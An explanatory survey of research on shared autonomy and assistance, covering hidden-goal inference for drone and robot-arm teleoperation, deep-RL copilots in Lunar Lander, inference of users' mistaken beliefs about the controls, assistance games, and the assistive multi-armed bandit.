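# InterACT Lab research on shared autonomy and assistance

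## The problem of helping a person whose goal is hidden

Shared autonomy combines a person's input with a machine's own decisions to reach the person's goal. Suppose someone wants to land a drone at a spot they have chosen for a later task but have not told anyone about. They fly badly because a drone has many things to control at once and does not respond as a beginner expects. An onboard computer could fly it well, but its sensors cannot detect which spot the person has in mind. It has to infer the spot mainly from the person's control inputs, which are unreliable because the person is a poor pilot. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) opens with a case of this kind.

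The InterACT Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, develops algorithms for robots and other AI systems that work with and around people. Anca Dragan founded and runs the lab. She is on leave from her associate professorship at Berkeley to head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, according to her biography on the conference-talk site Underline. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at the lab and their colleagues worked on several versions of the drone pilot's problem, starting from a mathematical description that others had built.

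### The drone as a decision problem

That description begins with a Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step. At each moment the drone is in some state $s$ (its position, speed and tilt), someone or something chooses an action $a$ (a setting of the motors), and the physics of flight gives a probability for each possible next state $s'$. These probabilities are the dynamics. A reward function scores outcomes by how well they serve what the person wants, so a soft landing on the right spot earns a lot and a crash costs a lot. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected after taking it in a given state, and if every later action is the best available, Q-values obey

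$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward function and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An assistant with the right Q-values would only have to take the highest-scoring action each time.

The reward depends on a landing spot that the drone's assistant cannot see. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model for acting when part of the state is hidden. The machine receives observations that depend on the hidden part, keeps a belief (a probability for each thing the hidden part might be) and chooses its actions based on that belief. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) models shared autonomy as a POMDP. The full state is a pair $(x, g)$, where $x$ is the visible state of the world and $g$ is the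 person's goal, which stays fixed throughout. The person's inputs help to move the drone and also serve as observations of $g$. For example, a push to the left is slight evidence for every landing spot on the left.

The formulation rests on three assumptions, which Reddy and colleagues state and then drop. The assistant must know the dynamics, the possible goals, and how the person acts when pursuing each goal. None of these is readily available for a drone. Fitting an accurate model of flight can be harder than learning to fly. A pilot may recognise a good landing place when they see it but be unable to describe one beforehand, so the possible goals cannot be listed in advance. People also make systematic mistakes that the usual models of behaviour do not allow for.

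Those usual models treat the person as noisily optimal: they know what they want and usually, though not always, pick the best action. In the common mathematical version the probability of an input $u$ grows exponentially with its Q-value for the person's goal,

$$P(u \mid x, g) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q_g(x,u)\right)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q_g(x,u')\right)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At zero their inputs are random, and as $\beta$ grows their inputs become closer to perfect. In between, they make small mistakes much more often than serious ones. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the goal after each input, $P(g \mid u) \propto P(u \mid x, g)\,P(g)$.

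Suppose there are two landing pads ahead, one slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right, and the assistant starts at even odds with $\beta = 1$. Suppose also that a push to the left is worth one point more than a push to the right if the person wants the left pad, and one point less if they want the right one. Each push to the left then multiplies the odds on the left pad by about 2.7. One push raises the assistant's belief in the left pad from 50% to 73%, and three raise it to 95%. A push straight ahead doesn't change the belief because it is equally good for both pads.

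Javdani and colleagues update the belief about the person's goal from the person's inputs alone, because the drone's actual path also reflects the assistant's corrections once it starts to steer. If the assistant counted that path as evidence, it would treat its own corrections as evidence of what the person wants, and would become steadily more confident in whichever goal it had favoured by chance.

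### Why predicting first gives little help

By their account, most earlier systems first predicted the person's goal and helped only when confidence in the prediction was high enough. They call this approach predict-then-act. It works badly with the two pads because the pilot spends most of the flight pushing forward, which is right for either pad. The system therefore gives each pad a probability of around 50% until the last turn, when there is hardly any flying left to help with.

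Javdani and colleagues measured the delay in a feeding task, where people used a joystick to steer a robotic arm towards one of several bites of food on a plate. On average, the predict-then-act method assisted only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold. Participants commented that the most useful early help was turning the fork the right way and bringing it close to the food, which is help that is the same for every bite.

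An assistant can give that sort of help without settling on a goal by choosing the action with the best average result over everything the person might want. Suppose flying forward is worth 8 points whichever pad the person wants, while turning left is worth 9 if they want the left pad and 4 if they don't. At even odds, turning left averages 6.5 points, so the assistant flies forward. Turning left becomes the better choice only when the assistant is more than 80% sure that the person wants the left pad.

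Solving a POMDP exactly is generally out of reach when states and actions vary continuously, as they do for an arm or a drone. Javdani and colleagues approximate the solution with hindsight optimisation, which scores each action as though the goal will come to light at the very next step:

$$Q(b,u,a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x,u,a).$$

Here $b(g)$ is the assistant's current belief in goal $g$, and $a$ is its action after it has seen the input $u$. The formula uses costs to minimise, whereas the drone example uses rewards to maximise, but this changes only the signs. The formula rests on the assumption that the assistant's uncertainty will resolve by itself, so the assistant never acts just to gather information. For instance, it will not fly the drone to a place where the pilot's next push would reveal the goal. This is a tolerable loss for an assistant that receives input all the time, and perhaps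 a benefit, since earlier work suggested that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as an oracle to consult.

In the experiments with the robotic arm, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick movement using the newer method than using a predict-then-act method that Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa had published in 2013. Participants preferred the newer method for feeding, but their preferences showed no statistical difference for a simpler grasping task. In a third experiment, a person and a robot wrapped gifts side by side. With the newer method, people spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot, but the results for total time were mixed, because a robot that commits to one goal can use a better-optimised motion planner. The benefit of acting under uncertainty therefore depends on how late the goal becomes clear and on what the robot could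 have done with a firm prediction.

### Inferring what a person wants from what they do

A list of possible landing pads captures only part of what a pilot may want. The pilot might also care about staying away from bystanders or saving the battery, and a reward function can represent all of these preferences at once. Dragan has described the question of what to optimise as the centre of her work. In *What to optimize for*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, she called it deeper and harder than the question of how to optimise.

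Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to approach that question. It starts with a record of what someone did and looks for the reward function they were pursuing, assuming they acted optimally or nearly so. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inferring which of two pads a pilot is heading for is a small instance of the inverse problem, with one candidate reward function per pad. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that, in general, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A pilot who flies straight to the pad may be in a hurry or may be saving the battery, and the flight path alone doesn't show which. Noisy optimality relaxes the assumption of perfect behaviour but does not remove this ambiguity.

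### From a model of assistance to assistance games

Researchers at Oregon State University were meanwhile studying the same problem in office software and household help. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) define a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which a person has one of a finite set of goals and takes turns acting with an assistant. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. It tries to maximize the person's total reward, and it can normally choose to do nothing. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) uses an example from earlier work in which the person crosses a grid of rooms to fetch something and the assistant saves them trouble by opening doors. The assistant might open the doors on the way to the most likely destination, or a door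 that lies on the way to many destinations.

Finding the best policy for such an assistant is computationally hard. Even when the world itself is deterministic, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. But the worst cases are unusual ones in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

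Fern and Tadepalli get a much better result by restricting the setting. They assume that the person is competent alone and always accepts useful help, and that a wrong offer does no harm. The assistant then needs only a short-sighted rule, which is to offer the action most likely to suit the person's goal, given the goals still possible. Each refusal rules out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. If a computer user is heading for one of 16 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most four bad suggestions. This limit does not apply to helping a drone pilot, because a wrong correction moves the drone.

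In these models the person is part of the environment and follows some policy that the assistant learns to adapt to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player in their cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game. The game begins with a random draw of the initial state and of a parameter $\theta$, which determines the reward function. Both players know the prior distribution over $\theta$, but only the person sees its value. At every step both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the assistant's. An assistant that watches someone make coffee in the morning should not adopt the goal of having coffee itself, and the shared reward prevents this because the assistant's objective is always the person's reward.

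The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. The person goes first and can make two items in any mix. The assistant then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips, and the assistant starts out considering every value of $\theta$ equally likely. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. An assistant that assumes the person is acting as they would alone concludes that $\theta$ is above one half, 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04, but the assistant infers that the two items matter about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.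 The person's best choice can therefore change when an assistant is watching, and an assistant that doesn't expect this will misread a person who is trying to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this game reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, because $\theta$ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. POMDPs are far easier to solve than general games with private information on both sides. The best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about $\theta$. The number of actions in the reduced problem still grew exponentially with the number of possible reward parameters. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Dragan, 2018) removed that exponential factor and relaxed the requirement that the person be rational.

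Such models are known more generally as assistance games, two-player models in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that the assistant does not know at the start. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Dragan co-supervised, treats the 2016 game as the base case of assistance games.

### What a designer has to settle

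The designer of the drone's assistant must first decide what feedback it can learn from. A pilot may only be able to say after each flight whether the landing was right, and Reddy and colleagues designed their copilot for this situation. The designer must also consider whether the pilot misjudges the controls. Random slips tend to cancel out over many inputs. But a pilot who believes the drone is more sluggish than it is will push too hard every time, and under a noisily optimal model each of those pushes counts as evidence for the wrong landing spot.

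A third question is whether the pilot knows what they want. All the models discussed so far, from Javdani's to the 2016 game, assume that the person has a fixed goal or reward function and knows what it is. A pilot who is still trying out landing places has no fixed goal to reveal, and their choices show only what they have learned up to that point. The remaining question is whether the assistant should learn the reward function before acting on it or keep learning while it helps.

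## Correcting a person's controls as they act

A copilot that changes a pilot's controls in mid-flight needs a way to learn which changes help. In February 2018, Reddy and colleagues trained one on a success signal, given at the end of each flight, that indicates whether the flight went as the pilot wanted. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), published three months later, presents a method that doesn't need this signal. The method estimates a pilot's mistaken beliefs about the controls and then corrects for them.

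The first method suits tasks where success is easy to recognise but hard to describe in advance, and where nobody has a good model of how the machine responds. The second suits pilots whose errors follow a pattern, but it requires such a model and recordings of people attempting tasks whose aims are known.

### Learning from success and failure

The first method splits the reward function into two terms:

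$$R(s,a,s') = R_{\text{general}}(s,a,s') + R_{\text{feedback}}(s,a,s').$$

The general term covers what any pilot would want, and a programmer can write it beforehand. Most of the experiments used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a small spacecraft down to a site between two flags. In this game, the general term penalises speed and tilt. The feedback term depends on a goal known only to the pilot. The copilot has no formula for this term and only receives its value, typically once per flight. The value is a large positive number for landing at the right site and a large negative one for crashing. Because the two terms are separate, the copilot can learn in a simulator to avoid crashes and needs a person only for the later part of its training.

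Only the player can see the flags, so the copilot can infer the landing site only from what the player presses. Reddy and colleagues add the player's input to the copilot's sensor readings. A neural network takes in both and estimates a Q-value for each action, without a list of goals or a model of the player. If landings on the left earn rewards mainly when the player has been pressing left, the network can learn that connection from the rewards alone.

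The obvious next step would be to execute the action with the highest Q-value, but this would damage the copilot's own source of information. People steer by watching what their last input did. If the craft keeps ignoring them, their inputs get worse, and the copilot has nothing else to go on. The method therefore discards the bad actions and executes whichever remaining action is closest to the person's:

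$$A_\alpha = \left\{a : Q'(\tilde{s},a) \ge (1-\alpha)\max_{b} Q'(\tilde{s},b)\right\}, \qquad a_{\text{executed}} = \underset{a \in A_\alpha}{\arg\max}\; f(a, a^h).$$

Here $A_\alpha$ is the set of allowed actions, $\tilde{s}$ is the sensor readings and the person's input $a^h$, and $f$ measures how similar two actions are. In Lunar Lander, $f$ counts how many of the two settings, steering and main engine, the actions share. $Q'$ is an action's Q-value minus the lowest Q-value of any action in that situation.

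Suppose four actions have Q-values of −10, −12, −15 and −20. Subtracting the lowest gives $Q'$ values of 10, 8, 5 and 0. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, an action needs a $Q'$ of at least 4, so the pilot can take any action except the worst. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the minimum rises to 8 and only the best two actions are allowed. When $\alpha$ is 0, only the best action is allowed, and when it is 1, the pilot has full control. The subtraction is needed because, with the original negative values, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 would set the minimum at −4, which no action reaches.

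### What the copilot achieved

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots. The laggy pilot plays optimally except that it repeats its previous action 85% of the time. The noisy pilot takes a random action 30% of the time. The sensor pilot ignores gravity and fires the side thruster that pushes towards the site.

| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
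|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| None | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |

Alone, the copilot seldom crashes but rarely lands in the right place, because it has no information about where that is. Together, the copilot and the laggy pilot do much better than either does alone, though still far below the optimal pilot's 72%. Most of the improvement comes from avoiding crashes.

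The evidence that the copilot adapts to its particular pilot is weaker. A copilot trained with no pilot raised the laggy pilot's success rate to 29%, almost the same as the 31% from a copilot trained with that pilot. A copilot trained with the noisy pilot raised it to 38%. Each figure comes from 100 flights, so gaps of a few points mean little. Only the sensor pilot clearly needed a copilot trained with it. It succeeded on 46% of flights with that copilot, and on 10% or fewer with copilots trained any other way. The sensor pilot signals a direction, and its copilot has to do the flying rather than correct a competent pilot's mistakes.

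The copilot can also do worse without a model of the pilot. When the possible landing sites were known and the laggy pilot was roughly noisily optimal, the copilot performed better with an estimate of the site inferred by Bayes' rule than with the raw key presses. An estimate from a separate network trained to predict the site also beat the raw key presses, but by less. A designer who has a decent model of the user should therefore use it.

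Twelve people then played 30 rounds alone and 30 with a copilot, with $\alpha$ set to 0.6. The standard game was too hard for them, so the researchers made the lander's legs sturdier. All twelve landed in the right place significantly more often with the copilot and crashed significantly less. With its help, they also succeeded more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often. A person's input contains mistakes as well as information about the goal, and a rule that defers to that input lets some mistakes through. Players said the copilot helped them avoid crashes but found it somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in stabilising the craft.

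In the last experiment, four people flew a real quadrotor using only the view from its camera. They had 30 seconds to land on a pad with the camera facing a chosen object, such as a red chair. The copilot could locate the pad but had no information about which object the pilot had in mind. With the copilot's help, success rose and crashes fell significantly, but Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few participants.

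In that experiment, $\alpha$ was 1 while the pilot pressed a key, so the drone followed the pilot's command exactly. When the pilot let go, $\alpha$ was 0 and the copilot flew. Pilots turned the camera towards the object and then left the rest to the copilot. The result therefore supports dividing the work between pilot and copilot, but provides little evidence about correcting commands as people give them.

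### Correcting for mistaken beliefs about the controls

The second method addresses systematic errors. Psychologists have found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move. A pilot who does this will brake too late on every approach. Reddy and colleagues treat such a pilot as acting nearly optimally given their internal dynamics, or beliefs about how the vehicle moves, and try to infer those beliefs.

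Engineers usually learn a machine's dynamics by recording what each action leads to. That doesn't work for beliefs, because the recording shows what happened and not what the pilot expected. The expectation has to come from the pilot's choices. The method links the two through a soft Q-function:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a).$$

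$T$ is the pilot's internal dynamics, so the equation gives the value of an action as the pilot sees it. $V$ is a smoothed version of the maximum in the ordinary equation. For two actions worth 3 and 0, $V$ is 3.05, and for two actions worth 3 each, it is 3.69. Given these Q-values, the pilot chooses in the usual noisily optimal way.

Inverse soft Q-learning runs this reasoning backwards. It takes recordings of someone attempting several tasks, indexed by $i$, whose reward functions are known. It then searches for one set of beliefs $T$, shared by all the tasks, and a Q-function for each task that together minimise

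$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \; + \; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2.$$

The first part is small when the Q-functions make the recorded actions likely. In the second part, $\delta_i$ is the gap between the two sides of the soft Q equation, and $\rho$ sets how heavily the gap counts. This penalty ensures that a person with beliefs $T$ could hold these Q-values. If the states are continuous, the method checks the equation only at a sample of them.

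A single task isn't enough to identify a pilot's beliefs about the controls. If the only task is to land on the left pad, a pilot who believes that every control leads there might press anything, so this absurd belief fits any recording. Adding a task of landing on the right pad rules it out, because the same beliefs now have to fit both sets of actions.

Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs with an "action-intent prior", which assumes that the pilot expects each control to do something that one of the controls really does. A pilot may think the left button moves the craft down, for example, but not that it moves the craft instantly across the map. In a grid-world simulation, the prior helped when the simulated user had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but its effect was inconsistent when the mix-up varied from place to place.

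Once the system has estimated the person's beliefs, it can correct their controls. Suppose someone believes that a thrust of $k$ moves the craft $k$ metres, when it actually moves the craft $2k$ metres. To go 4 metres, they press 4, which would take them 8. The system infers that they expect to move 4 metres and executes a thrust of 2. More generally, it picks the action whose real result is closest to the one the person expected. This requires inferring where the person expects to be a moment later, but not their final destination.

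### The test with real players

Twelve people played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites, each a separate task. Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, set the game's physics. The fitting procedure estimated the physics under which people's play would have made the most sense. The estimated game was slower than the real one, so the players were steering as though the lander moved more gently than it did.

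Correcting for this significantly raised the success rate and lowered the crash rate. In tests comparing each player with and without help, $F(1,11)$ was 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, with $p < 0.0001$ for both. Players switched between actions 84 times a minute with help and 18 times without, which let them keep the craft steadier. Their average rating of "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7, while the change for "My actions were carried out" was small and not statistically significant. The theory predicts this closer match between what players meant and what happened.

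Two features of the study limit how much it shows about individual beliefs. The model used to help each player came from earlier players' unassisted flights, and a model fitted later to the player's own flights was the same, so the system was correcting a mistake that the players shared. The study also compared assisted flight only with unassisted flight. The correction reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, so some of the benefit may have come from slower flight, whatever the players believed.

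The method has other limits. For continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues describe a person's beliefs with at most seven numbers, and say that using more would require better ways to rule out implausible answers. They also assume that these beliefs stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the controls awkward, but less reasonable for a beginner who improves with every flight. The system also needs the real dynamics and the reward functions of the training tasks.

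### Why beliefs and wants are hard to infer together

The requirement for known rewards is hard to remove. A pilot who keeps pushing left may want the left pad and understand the controls, or may want the right pad and think the controls are reversed. Both explanations fit the behaviour, and they can't be told apart without knowing which pad the pilot wants. Reddy and colleagues report that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult. In a grid-world test, a rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards.

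Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of the problem. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ plus a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the policy $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the observed policy. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

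The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not be the right one, because some very simple explanations are useless. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, and another is that they want to do exactly what they do at each moment. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these are about as simple as any explanation can be, while a realistic account of human biases is much more complicated. This part of their argument is informal and depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Another part is harder to escape, because one can reverse both the wants and the planner in any sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it. The behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer.

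Inference is still possible despite this result. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and say that an observer has to start with them, because they cannot be learned from observation alone. The lander study makes two such assumptions: the players want to land between the flags, and they act nearly optimally given what they believe.

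### Later ways of sharing control

Later work has mostly tried to reduce what the first method needs. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained their copilot without the success signal or any model of the pilot. The copilot is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into examples like the ones it trained on, which here are actions from expert flights to many different sites. It adds some noise to the pilot's action and then removes the noise, which moves the action towards something an expert might do. The amount of noise serves the same purpose as $\alpha$. Too little leaves the pilot's mistakes in place, while too much preserves so little of the pilot's action that the craft may go to the wrong site.

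Seventeen people succeeded in 1.76% of their Lunar Lander flights without this copilot and 32.35% with it. But the method needs expert demonstrations, and Yoneda and colleagues got theirs by training an expert with reinforcement learning, which requires a reward function. The method is also slow because it removes noise in many small steps. *FlashBack* (2025) uses a related kind of model that needs only one or a few steps.

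*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) removes the adjustable setting for when the copilot steps in. The copilot overrides the pilot only if its own action is better for every goal the pilot might have. It would allow a left turn, which could be right for some landing site, but would stop the craft from flipping over. In a study of Lunar Lander, eight people succeeded in 14.0% of flights alone, 68.2% with a diffusion copilot that was always active, and 91.7% with this rule. The always-active copilot had the fewest crashes (3.6% of flights, against 8.2% with the rule), but 13.8% of its flights ran out of time without landing. The rule depends on good estimates of each action's value for each goal, which again came from an expert trained in simulation.

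The recent work closest to the 2018 copilot is *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a real robot arm. It keeps the split reward and gives the copilot the person's command as an observation. The copilot adds a small correction to each command. It trains in simulation with a stand-in for the human operator that replays snippets from less than five minutes of real recordings. Sixteen people used it to thread nuts, mesh gears and insert pegs, with clearances under a millimetre. It improved success rates over direct control, by up to 30% for nut threading. Sha and colleagues assume that people steer the same way with help as without it, though the February 2018 paper had listed users' adaptation to the copilot as an open problem.

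*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pretrained model, without further training, to turn camera images and a spoken instruction into robot arm movements. The model does most of the moving, and the person takes over just before the arm grasps or releases something, where such models often fail. This is nearly the reverse of the 2018 arrangement, in which the person steered and the machine corrected.

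*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) returns to inferring the operator's goal. Earlier systems needed a fixed list of goals, but this one uses a language model to propose likely goals as the scene changes, such as putting food in the oven once the operator has opened it. The operator's joystick movements then raise or lower each goal's probability. The robot helps only when one goal's probability passes 80%, and even then its own motion gets a weight of just 10%, so the person can always override it. If no goal fits the movements, the person has full control. Because the robot waits until it is confident, it gives up some early help, a drawback Javdani and colleagues found in predict-then-act systems.

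Twelve people tried this system, direct control and two other recent systems on tabletop tasks. This system's success rates and completion times were similar to direct control's, but people spent less of the time steering, and 11 of the 12 liked it best. Eight ranked the system from *SAPS* (2026) last. That system blends a person's commands with those of a pretrained model, and some complained that it resisted their inputs. *SAPS* cites an earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some preferred to keep control even when giving it up would have improved their results.

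## Helping a person who is still learning what they like

The copilots described so far assist a pilot who knows where they want to land. But someone rearranging their desk may not know which layout they like until they have worked with it, so many of their early choices are experiments. A robot that treats the person as noisily optimal will mistake those experiments for preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help such a person, using about the simplest model in which the problem arises.

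### A bandit problem for two

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem named after slot machines. It has several arms, and each one pays random rewards from its own fixed distribution, which the player doesn't know at the start. In every round the player pulls one arm and sees what it pays. Pulling the arm that has done best so far makes use of what the player knows, but only pulling the others can show that an early impression of them was wrong. Regret measures what the player loses by not pulling the best arm every time:

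$$\bar{R}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right).$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the arm pulled in round $t$. If the best arm averages 0.8 and the player spends 10 of 100 rounds on an arm that averages 0.5, the regret is 3. A policy is consistent if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, which means the player may never stop making mistakes but makes them less and less often.

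In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on which arms the assistant has pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and what it paid. The assistant doesn't see the reward.

The reward represents something like how much the person enjoys a new desk layout. The robot cannot measure this and can learn about it only from what the person suggests next. This makes the problem an assistance game in which neither the person nor the robot knows the reward function at the start. The person learns in some fixed way, and the designer looks for the robot policy that gives the pair the least regret.

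### When copying the person fails

Helping is easy if the person already knows what they like. If they suggest the best arm more often than any other and their slips are independent from round to round, an assistant can keep its total regret finite, however long the game lasts, by always pulling the arm they have suggested most often (Proposition 1). With two arms worth 0.8 and 0.5, and a person who suggests the better one 90% of the time, the bound on expected regret is 0.75 for the whole game. In an ordinary bandit problem, regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Proposition 3 gives a looser guarantee that copying the most frequent suggestion is consistent whenever the person suggests the best arm most often.

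Proposition 4 shows that the same assistant can fail with a greedy learner, who always suggests the arm with the highest average so far. Suppose the person knows that a safe arm is worth 0.5. A second arm, which they have never tried, pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise pays nothing. They suggest it in the first round out of curiosity, the assistant pulls it, and it pays 0. Its average is now 0, so in the second round the person suggests the safe arm. Each arm now has one suggestion, and if ties go to the latest one, the assistant pulls the safe arm. The person learns nothing new and suggests the safe arm again. This repeats in every later round, so the pair earns 0.3 less per round on average than it would from the second arm.

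The first pull of the unknown arm gives no reward 20% of the time, so the long-run expected loss is at least 0.06 per round and the pair is not consistent. Chan and colleagues prove the proposition in the same two steps. They show that once the person and the assistant both choose the known arm in the same round, they choose it in every later round, and that there is a real chance they reach such a round.

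A greedy person acting alone would get stuck in the same way, so the assistant didn't cause the mistake. But it misreads the evidence that could have led it to help. By round 50, the person has suggested the safe arm 49 times, all because of one disappointing pull. The assistant treats these suggestions as if they came from someone who knew their own preferences, in which case they would be overwhelming evidence that the safe arm was better.

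The assistant can avoid this by trying arms on the person's behalf. By Proposition 2, some assistant makes the pair consistent as long as the arm the person suggests most often is the one with the best average so far. In the proof, the assistant tries each arm in rounds scheduled in advance and pulls the most frequently suggested arm in all other rounds. There are infinitely many scheduled rounds, but they make up an ever smaller share of the game. These trials bring the person's averages close to the true values, so the person ends up suggesting the best arm most often, and the average reward lost per round to the trials shrinks to zero.

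In the example, the assistant could schedule the unknown arm for rounds 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. If that arm gives a reward of 1 in rounds 4 and 9, its average rises to two thirds and the person starts suggesting it in round 10. By round 16 it has as many suggestions as the safe arm, and the assistant switches to it. After bad luck, the person may go back to the safe arm for a while, but the scheduled trials continue and eventually correct the mistake. Only about 100 of the first 10,000 rounds are scheduled trials.

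This fix means overriding the person's request in some rounds. In a bandit problem, a bad pull yields one low reward and has no other consequences, but a drone's copilot could not try out landing sites with so little risk.

### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

People who learn better alone do not always do better with help. Proposition 5 shows this with a simple policy called win-stay-lose-shift. Suppose every reward is either 1 or 0. If the last pull gave 1, the person suggests the same arm again, and if it gave 0, they suggest one of the others at random. Alone, they do badly because they leave even the best arm every time it gives 0. With two arms that give 1 with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, they pull the worse one two sevenths of the time however long they play, so they average about 0.086 less per round than if they always pulled the better one.

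But an assistant that knows the person follows this rule can infer every reward from the next suggestion. The reward was 1 if the person suggests the same arm again and 0 if they suggest another. The assistant then has the same information as a player in an ordinary bandit problem. It can use the best known method for that problem, treating the suggestions only as evidence of past rewards and not as advice, so the pair achieves the lowest regret possible. A greedy person tells the assistant much less, because they may suggest the same arm again whether its last reward was 1 or 0.

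Chan and colleagues generalise this with a bound on how much the suggestions must convey. If there are $N$ arms, each equally likely to be the best, and the assistant picks a wrong one with probability at most $f$, then

$$I(j^*; h_1, \ldots, h_t) \ge (1-f)\log_2 N - 1.$$

The left side is the mutual information between the best arm $j^*$ and the suggestions $h_1$ to $h_t$, the number of bits by which the suggestions reduce uncertainty about which arm is best. For 16 arms and an error rate of 10%, the suggestions must convey at least $0.9 \times 4 - 1 = 2.6$ bits. Naming one of the 16 arms would take 4 bits. Any successful pair must meet this minimum (Proposition 6), but meeting it does not guarantee success.

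The suggestions must also carry at least this much information about what the person has experienced. People cannot pass on what they haven't found out, so an assistant that always pulls the arm it currently thinks is best cannot match the best regret of an ordinary bandit player. Under such an assistant, the person never tries the other arms often enough.

### Tests with simulated people

Chan and colleagues tested these results on games with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and otherwise gave 0. The assistant was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier rounds. They used reinforcement learning with a simulated person to train a separate assistant for each way of learning. Training used the rewards to improve the assistant, but the assistant's only inputs were the person's suggestions and its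 own pulls.

Win-stay-lose-shift with assistance had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted policy. The table shows how much each simulated learner's total reward changed with help, first from an assistant trained for that learner and then from one trained for a noisily optimal person.

| Simulated learner | Right model of the person | Assumed noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
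| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The epsilon-greedy learner suggests the best arm so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Thompson sampling suggests each arm with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. The upper credible limit policy favours arms the learner is unsure about, and researchers have used it to model human choices. The Gittins index policy is close to optimal without help, so an assistant could improve it only a little. Performance instead fell slightly with the assistant. Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, since the assistant could have avoided any loss by always copying the learner's suggestion.

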